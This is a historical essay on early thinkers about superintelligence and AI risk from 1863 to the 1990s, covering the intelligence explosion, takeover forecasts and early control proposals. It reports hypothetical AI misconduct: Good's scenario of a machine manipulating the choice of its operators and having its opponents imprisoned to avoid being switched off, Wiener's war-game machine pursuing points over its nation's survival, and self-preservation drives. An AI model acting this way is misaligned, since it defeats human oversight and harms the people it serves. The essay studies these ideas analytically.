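# What the early thinkers on AI risk and superintelligence believed, and how they shaped the movement

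## Who the early figures were and what they disagreed about

The early thinkers on AI risk and superintelligence were mathematicians, engineers, philosophers, novelists and self-taught writers. Between the 1860s and the early 2010s, they argued that machines would one day exceed human intelligence, but they agreed on little else. Some expected the change to end disease and poverty. Others expected machines to replace humanity and were content with that, while a third group expected human extinction and wanted to prevent it. The field of AI safety and several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems inherited their vocabulary and disagreements.

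The early figures here are those who published on machines surpassing people before 2014, when the subject became mainstream and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) treats the book as the end of an era because it won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, reached a wide audience, and may have helped bring on the growth in research and funding that followed. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, puts the boundary in 2013 because that was when the field began to separate from transhumanism, with which it had been closely associated since 2000.

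In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2012), who then ran the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, traced the main arguments from 1863 to 1993 and found that they developed gradually as they passed from person to person. Novelists made several of them before any scientist did.

### The basic terms

Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. A superintelligence would also outdo the best chemists, generals and novelists at their own work. The British statistician I. J. Good had earlier used the term "ultraintelligent machine" for much the same thing.

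Good also named the intelligence explosion. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's argument in *Technological Singularity*. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines. It can therefore design a better machine, which can design a better one still. If the first such machine takes twelve months to design its successor, and each successor works twice as fast as its designer, then the next design takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the whole unending series finishes within two years. But if each redesign is also twice as hard as the one before, every design takes twelve months, and speed doubles only once a year. Good assumed something like the first case, and critics have usually argued for something like the second.

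Writers use "singularity" in different senses. John von Neumann, in a conversation that his fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam later paraphrased, applied it to the ever-accelerating pace of technology in general. Vinge meant the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which "our old models must be discarded". He gave the example of science fiction writers, who had once set the unknowable millions of years away but now found that careful extrapolation ran into it within decades. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *A singularity q + a* (2005), meant a later moment, when machines redesign themselves so quickly that unenhanced people can no longer follow. Vinge and Kurzweil therefore gave similar dates for the arrival of the machines themselves, though their dates for the singularity differ. Vinge would have been surprised by a singularity before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil set his at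 2045, but he expected human-level AI by the end of the 2020s and called that stage "just the precursor".

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. For example, the computer designer Danny Hillis said he was as fond of his body as anyone, but would take a silicon one if it let him live to 200. Bill Joy (2000) repeated the remark in *Why the future doesn’t need us*, but could not share his friend's calm. Many transhumanists hoped to overcome these limits by uploading, copying a mind into a computer by scanning and simulating the brain.

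An existential risk is one that would destroy intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its future. A plague that killed a third of humanity would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, the construction of things atom by atom, gave an example of an existential risk. In his scenario, artificial "bacteria", hardier than natural ones, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days.

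Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, illustrated the difficulty with a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory keeps making bottles until the unsaleable stock bankrupts the owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. It followed its instructions exactly, but they left out most of what the owner wanted. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, count this article among the first warnings by computer scientists. The word "alignment" came later. From about 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who co-founded the Singularity Institute, used the term "Friendly AI" for a superintelligence whose goals are reliably good for people. Burden calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of some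 particular person, institution or humanity as a whole, so by that definition an AI that faithfully served a tyrant would be aligned without being friendly.

### The figures

The fifteen people in the table supplied most of the arguments that later researchers took up. For each person, the table lists their first text to deal substantially with machines that surpass people, except that Max More's essay is about transhumanism as a whole. Several had touched on the subject earlier. Vinge, for instance, wrote a magazine column about the singularity in 1983.

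| Figure | Occupation | First major text on the subject | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | Mathematician | *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory* (a talk) | 1951 |
| I. J. Good | Statistician | *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* | 1959 |
| Norbert Wiener | Mathematician, founder of cybernetics | *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* | 1960 |
| Marvin Minsky | Computer scientist | Afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names* | 1984 |
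| Eric Drexler | Engineer | *Engines of Creation* | 1986 |
| Hans Moravec | Roboticist | *Mind Children* | 1988 |
| Max More | Philosopher | *Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy* | 1990 |
| Vernor Vinge | Mathematician and novelist | *Technological Singularity* | 1993 |
| Robin Hanson | Economist | *If Uploads Come First* | 1994 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught writer and researcher | *Staring into the Singularity* | 1996 |
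| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher | *How Long Before Superintelligence?* | 1998 |
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | 1999 |
| Anders Sandberg | Computational neuroscientist | *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* | 1999 |
| Bill Joy | Computer engineer, co-founder of Sun Microsystems | *Why the future doesn’t need us* | 2000 |
| Ben Goertzel | AI researcher | *Thoughts on AI Morality* | 2002 |

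Eleven of the fifteen texts date from 1984 to 2000, and all fifteen precede the advances in neural networks that began in 2012. The writers had no working example of the machines they were reasoning about, though Minsky, Moravec, Kurzweil and Goertzel built systems meant to see, read, move or reason. Joy, who had designed microprocessors and written much of the Berkeley version of Unix, said he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

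Some people not listed in the table also published notable work. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the danger from AI in a 2004 book, apparently without drawing on Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to preserve itself and acquire resources.

### The questions in dispute

The early figures disagreed on at least six questions, and a person's answer to one seldom determined their answer to another, so they don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists.

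The early figures disagreed with their critics, more than with one another, about whether superintelligence was possible. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that machines could not have minds. Burden reports that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. Among those who thought superintelligence possible, the expected date depended heavily on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knew. Vinge described an August 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority believed that the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power, and another minority suspected that they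 might fall short by a factor of ten billion. A correct estimate would have predicted only when the hardware would be ready, and Vinge expected the software to involve many false starts.

Early thinkers who expected powerful machines soon were not necessarily alarmed by them. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that machines able to tackle the hardest problems of science would arrive in 1978. He expected the end of disease to cause overpopulation and efficient robots to cause unemployment, but he thought the machines could give useful advice on both. He wanted a single machine under the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict, and wrote that the whole thing would be "cheap at the price". In 1960, Wiener gave no date for machines overtaking people and thought the brain would stay ahead at some level for a long time. He was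 still alarmed, because a machine that merely acts faster than its owners can follow may do its damage before they know to switch it off. Good had written in 1959, as lukeprog records, that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, but he seems to have trusted more than Wiener did that people could give a machine the right aims.

The early figures disagreed about how fast AI would go from roughly human level to superintelligence, whenever that change began. Later writers call this transition the takeoff. Vinge thought the human era might end a month or two after the first superhuman machine appeared, or even a day or two after. Hillis told Joy over dinner that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Kurzweil's view fell between these, with about sixteen years of smooth but accelerating progress from human-level AI to his singularity.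 Hanson and Yudkowsky later argued about this at length. The speed matters because a slow takeoff leaves time to notice and correct a mistake in a machine's goals, while a fast one may allow only one attempt to get them right.

The early figures disagreed about whether machines would acquire good values through intelligence and upbringing or whether somebody would have to work out how to instill them. Moravec thought machines would come to share human values without much help, because they would grow out of human society, learn its skills, and adopt its goals as children do. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that a mind of any level of intelligence could have any goal, however pointless it seems to people. Good took a more practical approach in 1970 and advised keeping an eye on the machines' motivation, "just as we should with politicians".

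The early figures also disagreed about whether the replacement of humanity would be a disaster. Moravec expected robots to succeed people and regarded them as humanity's heirs. Joy thought the same forecast described extinction, and wrote that the robots "would in no sense be our children". The best outcome Vinge hoped for, and the one Kurzweil expected, was that people would merge with the technology and become their own successors, in which case it is hard to say whether anyone has been replaced. These views rested on different ideas of what was worth preserving: the human species, particular human beings, or minds of any kind.

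If minds are what matter, then much depends on whether machines could be conscious. Good reasoned in 1970 that a world of unconscious machines would have a value of exactly zero, because nobody would be left to take an interest in it. He still ranked that world above a society where most people live in misery. He did not claim to know whether the machines would be conscious, and had suggested in his 1962 essay that they might feel pleasure and pain. Searle, arguing with Kurzweil in 1998, insisted that robots could not be conscious. Even if Searle was right, the danger would remain. A homing missile, as Good pointed out, behaves as if it had a motive, and it can destroy its target without feeling one.

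The early figures disagreed most sharply about what people should do. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Moravec gave another reason to build it in 1988, arguing that a plague or an asteroid will come sooner or later and that a more capable culture has a better chance of surviving it. Joy wanted to stop. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, modeled on the American decision to abandon biological weapons.

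Kurzweil replied to Joy in *Promise and Peril* (2000). The two largely agreed on the facts. Joy thought an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and Kurzweil wrote that he often defended Joy against people who called such machines infeasible. But Kurzweil objected that banning whole fields would push the work underground, where only the least responsible people would do it. He preferred regulation, technical defences and narrow prohibitions, such as a guideline against building machines that can reproduce themselves in the natural environment. In his own reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), More called relinquishment unrealistic. Vinge had already argued that even frightened governments could not stop the development of superintelligence, because every advance in automation gives an advantage to whoever makes it, though he thought people might still influence how it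 began. Yudkowsky first tried to hasten superintelligence and later called for a halt.

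## From Samuel Butler to I. J. Good: the first warnings and the intelligence explosion, 1863 to 1998

The demand that people stop building such machines is more than a century older than Joy's essay. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman living in the back country of Canterbury province who later became a novelist. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its reasoning to clocks and steam engines.

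### Butler's evolving machines

Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life beside the plants and animals, all of it descended from the lever. People keep and copy the machines that serve them and abandon the rest, which acts on machines as natural selection acts on animals. The watch, for example, is a small descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and Butler thought it might one day drive clocks to extinction. Machines were also changing far faster than living things. Engineers were giving them "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expected to do for machines what intellect had done for people, and he believed that in the course of ages people would become the inferior race.

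Butler expected machines to look after people much as people look after horses and dogs, because machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. He thought that humans might well be more comfortable than before. The machines would need this help until they could reproduce by themselves, and he observed that machinery already helped to make machinery. He warned of a gradual loss of control, as more people each day spent their lives tending machines. He nevertheless ended by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. He wrote that anyone who called this impossible would only prove that human servitude had already begun.

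By his own account, Butler did not believe any of it. He reworked the letter into the chapters on machines in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which some reviewers took for an attack on Darwin. Butler apologised to Darwin for the misunderstanding in a letter of 11 May 1872, calling the machine takeover an "obviously absurd theory" that he had first worked out "for mere fun". In the novel, he aimed it at Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), which defended Christianity by drawing analogies with nature. He meant the chapters to show how easily a clever writer can use the same method to make an absurd conclusion plausible. His preface to the second edition of *Erewhon* gives a similar explanation but does not name Joseph Butler's book.

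Butler had a reason to play the idea down, since he admired Darwin and was anxious not to offend him. He also returned to the subject more often than one would expect of a passing joke. He enlarged the letter for a London paper in 1865, and in 1901 he recalled a second newspaper article that looked at machines from a different point of view and led him to a biological theory he still thought sound. According to Rekveld's *darwin among the machines*, the historian Lewis Mumford thought Butler was joking only when he called for the machines' destruction. But Butler disowned the whole theory in his letter to Darwin, which counts against Mumford's view. Butler probably found the argument interesting and its conclusion ridiculous. Later readers ignored the disclaimer, and both Turing and Wiener cited him as having foreseen machines taking control.

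### Von Neumann's threshold and Turing's prediction

In Butler's letter, machines remain dependent on people because they cannot reproduce. In 1948 John von Neumann showed that self-reproducing machines are logically possible. They had seemed impossible because a machine tool must contain a description of the part it makes as well as the means of making it, so it is more complicated than the part. By that reasoning, each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. Living things, however, have produced descendants more complicated than themselves.

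To resolve the puzzle, von Neumann, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, imagined an automaton floating in a reservoir of simple parts, about a dozen kinds in all. It has three components and a set of instructions:

1. A constructor reads a coded description of any automaton and builds that automaton from the floating parts.
2. A copier duplicates any description.
3. A controller has the constructor build the automaton described, has the copier duplicate the description, puts the copy into the new automaton and turns it loose.
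4. The instructions describe the constructor, copier and controller themselves.

The automaton then builds a second constructor, copier and controller, and gives them a copy of the instructions, so the offspring can do the same. It uses the instructions twice, first as a plan to follow and then as a text to copy, so they do not have to contain a description of themselves, which would have to contain another description, and so on forever. If the instructions also include a plan for another device, the automaton will make that device too. An accidental change in that added plan produces offspring that can still reproduce but make something different, which von Neumann compared to a mutation.

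Von Neumann concluded that automata below some minimum level of "complication" can only make automata simpler than themselves, while those above it can make others that are equally complicated or more so. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he guessed that this minimum was in the millions of parts. ENIAC, then one of the largest computers, had about 20,000 vacuum tubes. He said that above the threshold, the process of automata building automata could become "explosive" if properly arranged. Muehlhauser quotes this passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity* and thinks that von Neumann came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. But an intelligence explosion requires machines that can design better machines, and von Neumann's automaton cannot do this. It can build something more complex than itself only if somebody supplies a longer description or a mutation happens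 to produce one.

Turing did expect machines to think, and he discussed the consequences in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He asked his audience to suppose that intelligent machines were possible. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Turing's machines would learn as a child does, improving through education and conversation, whereas Good's would redesign one another.

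In another BBC talk, broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing suggested that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though he thought humanity would still feel greatly humbled. He expected the danger to come within a thousand years, if it came at all. Turing liked to joke about the subject, and Jack Copeland, who later edited his papers, dismissed his remarks about machines taking control as "comic-strip stuff". The remarks are too brief to make a case for takeover, and Turing did not explain why a machine that outthinks people would want to rule them, or how it would do so.

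### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

Wiener described a danger that machines could pose without having desires of their own. His article, published in *Science* on 6 May 1960, grew out of a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December. He began by attacking the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. If that were true, he thought, people might reasonably assume they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

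His counterexample was a learning program for checkers (draughts) that ran on IBM computers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up quantities such as the number of pieces and their mobility, each multiplied by a weight, and plays the move with the highest score. Its weights never change, so an opponent can learn its habits and exploit them. The learning program also looked back over the games it had played, worked out which weights would best have separated the wins from the losses, and played on with those weights. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of play, such a program could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it. It was still clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, because it used the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a full one.

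Wiener granted that people can probably understand anything a machine does, given enough time, but they may not understand it until long after the machine has finished. An off switch doesn't solve this, because the operator has to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand up because his muscles, though sound, send the brain no information about where his legs are. If people cannot correct a machine while it is running, Wiener advised, they should be quite sure before they start it that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

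Wiener's more serious example, after the bottle factory that bankrupts its owner, was a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. It would have to train on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points. Wiener found the same pattern in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

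The article also makes an argument about slavery. People want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and Wiener thought these demands conflict. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. He wrote that as machines became more capable, the domination Butler had foreseen would come nearer. This argument depends on the machine being a rival with a mind of its own, which the examples of the bottle factory and the war game do not require.

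Arthur Samuel, the engineer who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In its central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. The machine's apparent intentions, in his view, are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by following the programmer's rules.

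This is a fair answer to Butler and to the comparison with slaves, since a checkers program, unlike a Greek slave, has no interests of its own. But it doesn't answer the example of the bottle factory, which has no will and ruins its owner by following instructions. Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions even helps explain how the harm arises. If a programmer tells a machine to win a war game, the machine may derive the further aim of giving up whatever earns no points, which may appall the programmer.

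Samuel and Wiener also disagreed about what the checkers program showed, and both had a point. Its final weights followed entirely from the program Samuel wrote and the games it had played, but Samuel could not have written the weights down beforehand. He was arguing about where a machine's behaviour comes from, while Wiener was arguing about whether anyone can foresee it in time. Samuel's position makes the programmer responsible for the result, and a programmer who accepts that responsibility has more reason to take Wiener's advice.

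Samuel did not change his mind. In a file dated March 1981, he praised Wiener's earlier paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery* as level-headed because Wiener had seen no great harm in computers when he wrote it. Samuel contrasted the paper with Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good had thought about intelligent machines since the Second World War, when he worked as a statistician under Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. The two men discussed thinking machines and an automatic chess player. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat describes Good's career in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*. Good told an interviewer in 1996 that the study of artificial neural networks had led him to write about ultraintelligent machines.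 These networks imitate the brain with many simple units and learn by strengthening or weakening the connections between them. IBM asked Good to assess the Perceptron, an early network that had learned to recognise simple visual patterns, and he decided that networks were as likely as ordinary programming to produce an intelligent machine.

Good wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could be set to design a better one, and that "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He predicted that people would hand all the problems of science and technology to the machines and no longer have to work. The passage is in a paper on perceptrons, which supports Good's own account of where the idea came from. Barrat dates the idea of an intelligence explosion too late, to talks that Good gave in the early 1960s, and suggests that the Cuban missile crisis and other dangers of the period may have encouraged it.

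He gave the argument its best-known form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes up a single paragraph, which can be set out as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
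4. Those machines can design better machines still, and so on.
5. Therefore an intelligence explosion will follow, and machines will leave human intelligence far behind.
6. Therefore the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first three statements are sound, because the third follows from the definition. The fourth is an assumption that Good did not state separately. He wrote that the machine could design "even better machines", which may mean machines better than people could design or machines better than itself. Only the first meaning follows from the definition. A machine might be a better designer than every human engineer and still be unable to improve on its own design. Von Neumann had shown that a machine can build something more complex than itself if it is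 given the plan, but Good's argument requires the machine to come up with the plan.

Even if every machine designs a better one, an explosion need not follow. Suppose the first machine's successor is better by ten points on some scale of design ability, the next by five, the next by two and a half, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but the total gain never reaches twenty points. The argument therefore works only if design ability keeps rising fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further improvements. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated Good's paragraph as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much more intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his definition does not establish how large those returns would be.

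The definition also compares the machine with any single person, but large groups of people design computers. A machine that outdoes the best engineer might still achieve less than an industry that employs thousands of engineers. This objection is weaker than the one about diminishing returns, because the machine's owners could build many copies and have them work together.

Good also had to explain why anybody would pay for such a machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had argued that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. A machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but if engineers could build one, Good thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. The extra money would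 buy work that no human could do, and better machines afterwards. His answer assumes that the step from human intelligence to something far beyond it is small. If the step were large, investors would have to pay for many unprofitable machines before they reached a profitable one, and Bowden's objection would be stronger.

Good's paper is mostly about the brain. He wanted to take "more of the magic" out of it, so that engineers would know what to build. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that neurons which fire together strengthen their connections, and that groups of them act as units called cell assemblies. Good modified this into a theory of "subassemblies", smaller groups within the assemblies, and used it to explain how a brain might physically store memories and meanings. He thought meaning was a form of economy, because somebody who remembers the meaning of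 a conversation doesn't have to remember every word. He believed an ultraintelligent machine would need the same economy, and would have to embody both memory and meaning in some physical form.

Good's view of the brain also shaped his view of hardware. In 1949 von Neumann had estimated that the nervous system had a million times as many components as the computers of the day, but that each electronic component worked about five thousand times faster than a neuron. This put the brain ahead by a factor of about two hundred. Good expected computers eventually to send pulses a million times faster than the brain, but he still concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with vast numbers of parts working at once, and would most likely use artificial neural circuits. He thought the subassembly theory might partly explain how the first machine behaved,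 but machines would design all the later ones, and he would not guess what principles they would use. If he was right, people would have some understanding of the first machine and perhaps none of its successors, so much would depend on the first one's cooperation.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was a Bayesian statistician, who treated probabilities as degrees of belief, so he presumably meant a chance somewhat better than even. Nobody had built such a machine by 2000. He expected people to fear and respect the machines, and perhaps to love them. He asked readers to discuss the matter outside science fiction because it seemed to him "very real and urgent".

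### How Good proposed to control the machine

In 1959 Good thought the important thing for controlling the machines would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Jack Williamson had already shown how that might go wrong in his 1947 story *With Folded Hands*. Its robots exist to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They do so by interfering in every part of human life, and they lobotomise anyone who resists. An order to serve people is not enough unless the machine also understands which services people want.

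By 1965 Good hoped that the machine would explain how to control it, and he made this a condition of his claim that it would be the last invention people need to make. Barrat complains that many people who quote the paragraph leave the condition out. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* and History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* both end the sentence before the condition, so Good seems to make the claim unconditionally. Vinge quoted the sentence in full.

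The condition asks for less than complete obedience, although it looks circular because a machine that honestly tells people how to control it is already under control in the most important respect. People would need truthful answers to only one kind of question, and they might manage to get those before they knew how to give the machine good aims in general. They would still have to check the answers, since a dishonest machine could recommend controls that do not work, and checking could be hard if the machine were much cleverer than they were.

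Good gave his most detailed warning in 1970, two years after the release of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for which Stanley Kubrick had consulted him about computers. Some people had proposed that operators stand ready to switch off the machine's power, much as Turing had suggested in 1951. Good replied, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes at length in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, that the machine could recommend who its operators should be and advise paying them well. It could choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", after the early nineteenth-century workers who smashed machinery, and eventually have them imprisoned or executed.

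Early in this story, the machine's owners follow its advice because it seems sensible, and giving advice is what they built it to do. The machine does not need to break a rule or escape. Wiener had worried that the operator would not know when to use the switch. In Good's story the operator knows when but does not want to use it, and later there is no human operator. Good advised people to keep an eye on the machines' motivation "if possible", but he did not explain how. The story also assumes that the machine wants to stay switched on. Good gave no reason why it would, and others supplied one only later.

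He argued that even if the machine had only a small chance of arriving soon, its effects would be so enormous, for good or ill, that it was not too early to discuss them. He called for an association to consider the subject and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. A small chance of an enormous effect can justify some preparation, so his argument does not depend on his forecast of a machine within the century. The Singularity Institute, one of the first organisations of the kind he had in mind, opened thirty years after his call and at first tried to bring the machine about sooner.

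In 1982 Good considered how a machine could behave ethically. He thought philosophers were nowhere near solving ethics after 2,500 years of work, so engineers who waited for a solution before designing an ethical machine might wait forever. He wrote that one approach "cannot be ruled out", though he did not recommend it, which was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems. This has the same weakness as his 1965 proviso, because people would have to trust the machine's answer before they had reason to trust the machine. The answer would also be harder to test than an off switch, which engineers can try out in a laboratory, because there is no agreed way to test a theory of ethics.

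### From survival to extinction

Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that "the survival of man depends on" building the machine early, but he defended this claim less carefully than he argued for the explosion. Barrat believes that Good had the nuclear arms race, war and pollution in mind, and that Bletchley Park had taught him that machines could rescue a country. Good wrote that the machines might solve problems created by "microbes and men", as well as the social problems that the machines themselves would cause. That is a reason to want such a machine, but it does not show that people would die out without one.

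Other writers soon said the machine could threaten humanity as well as save it. C. Maxwell Cade argued in 1966 that any nation able to build an ultraintelligent machine would want to use it for major policy decisions. The machine would give worse advice if the government withheld information, but sharing everything would mean handing over control. Nations that refused to hand over control would fall under the power of those that did. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz borrowed Good's sentence almost word for word, writing that human survival might depend on the early construction of the machine, but he added that the machine might instead take over and make the human race redundant.

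Good eventually shared the fear. In 1998, aged eighty-two, he wrote a short autobiographical note when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. Writing about himself in the third person, he recalled his sentence about survival, explained that he had written it during the Cold War, and said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He called people "lemmings" and thought that international competition meant they could not prevent the machines from taking over.

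According to Barrat, nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and probably only Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and close friend for about thirty years, knew that it existed. Barrat visited Pendleton after Good's death in 2009 and asked whether Good had ever discussed the intelligence explosion. Pendleton remembered that Good had changed his mind about it. Pendleton then searched Good's papers and gave Barrat a copy of the note.

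This is good evidence that Good had come to suspect the machines would cause human extinction. Barrat quotes Good's own words, and Pendleton remembered the change of mind before finding the document. But both the note and the recollection reached the public through Pendleton and then Barrat, whose book argued that the intelligence explosion would end badly and who was pleased to find that Good agreed. The note is also playful, and Good wrote that he "suspects", which is weaker than a firm prediction. In it he doesn't say when he changed his mind or explain how the machines would go from taking over to wiping people out.

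Barrat calls the note a U-turn, which is true of the sentence about survival but exaggerates how much Good's thinking changed overall. Good had listed extermination among the possible outcomes in 1959, made human control a condition in 1965, and imagined a machine executing its opponents in 1970. His confidence that people could do something about the danger seems to have changed more. In 1970 he still thought it worth starting an association to discuss safeguards, but by 1998 he believed that competition between nations made a machine takeover impossible to prevent.

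## Machine successors and the singularity: Minsky, Moravec, Solomonoff, Drexler and Vinge, 1970 to 1999

In 1998, Good wrote that he suspected machines would bring about human extinction. Two prominent AI researchers had already published similar forecasts and were content with them. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that humanity's "artificial progeny" would usurp it (passage reprinted at organism.earth). Marvin Minsky, who had helped found AI as a field in 1956, answered the title question of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) with "Yes, but they will be our children".

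### Why Moravec and Minsky welcomed successors

Moravec thought people inherited both genes and culture. He used "culture" to mean all the knowledge people keep in their brains, libraries and computers. Human beings still had to carry this knowledge, but machines did more of the work each year. Once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would be "out of a job". Moravec also thought ordinary death was wasteful, because a person's genes live on in relatives while much of what the person laboriously learned is lost.

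Moravec admitted that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", since even machines no cleverer than people would have great advantages in any competition. In a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he asked why anyone should rush to build them. He answered that a culture must grow quickly to survive rare disasters, and that one that grows fast enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever".

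A simple example shows how that could be true. Suppose a culture runs a 10 per cent risk of destruction every century. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 35 per cent, and its chance of lasting forever is zero. If the culture's growing capability instead halves the risk each century, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, its chance of lasting forever is about 81 per cent.

Moravec could leave the danger from the machines themselves out of the calculation because, in his view, a culture that passes from people to machines has survived. Anyone who cares about the people has to count the takeover as one of the disasters, and the argument for haste then depends on whether the machines prevent more risk than they create. Moravec's list of disasters also ranges from a deadly virus to the expansion of the sun, which is billions of years away and so no reason to hurry.

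In the mid-1990s, Moravec told the visiting journalist Charles Platt how he expected the succession to happen. Platt reported in *Superhumanism* that Moravec expected robots to be able to clean bathrooms and repair cars by about 2010. By 2020 robots would learn from their own successes, and by 2030 they would rehearse their plans in an internal model of the world. By about 2040 they would do every job at least as well as people. Companies would run themselves, and a tax on them would support everybody from birth.

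Platt asked whether robot-run companies might cheat on the tax. Moravec agreed that the arrangement was unstable, and said that designing the machines and the laws that control them would be "the most important thing humanity ever does". He expected control to fail first in space. A company might set up a research division among the asteroids and then go bankrupt, leaving behind "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The machines would compete and evolve very quickly. This weakens the case for Moravec's belief that robots would take on human values by growing up in human society. Machines that people had designed and trained might do so, but competition among ownerless machines would favour whatever goals helped them win.

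Minsky began his argument with ageing. Average lifespan had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, yet hardly anyone lived past 115, and he thought biology could not do much better. Surgeons would replace worn-out organs one at a time. They could not transplant a brain, because the patient would lose the knowledge that made him the same person. Engineers would have to build replacement brain parts that did the same work as the old ones. He thought the engineers could ignore most of the brain's fine detail, since the brain works despite many small variations in its cells.

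He also thought that human minds had stopped improving. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reviewed experiments on memory and found that people retain no more than about two bits of information per second. Someone who learned at that rate for twelve hours a day would not fill a compact disc in a hundred years. An artificial brain might have far more memory and think a million times faster, so half a minute would seem as long as a year.

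Minsky saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them", because he expected people to turn themselves into machines gradually. But his essay covers two different cases. A person whose brain is gradually replaced might survive as a machine, whereas a newly built mind with nobody's memories would not continue anyone's life, and calling it humanity's child does not settle how it will treat humans. Minsky asked how many "mind-children" there should be, what they should know and who should decide, but he offered no answers. He had touched on the dangers earlier, in his 1984 afterword to Vinge's *True Names*, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists beside Williamson's story about robots that obey their orders with terrible results.

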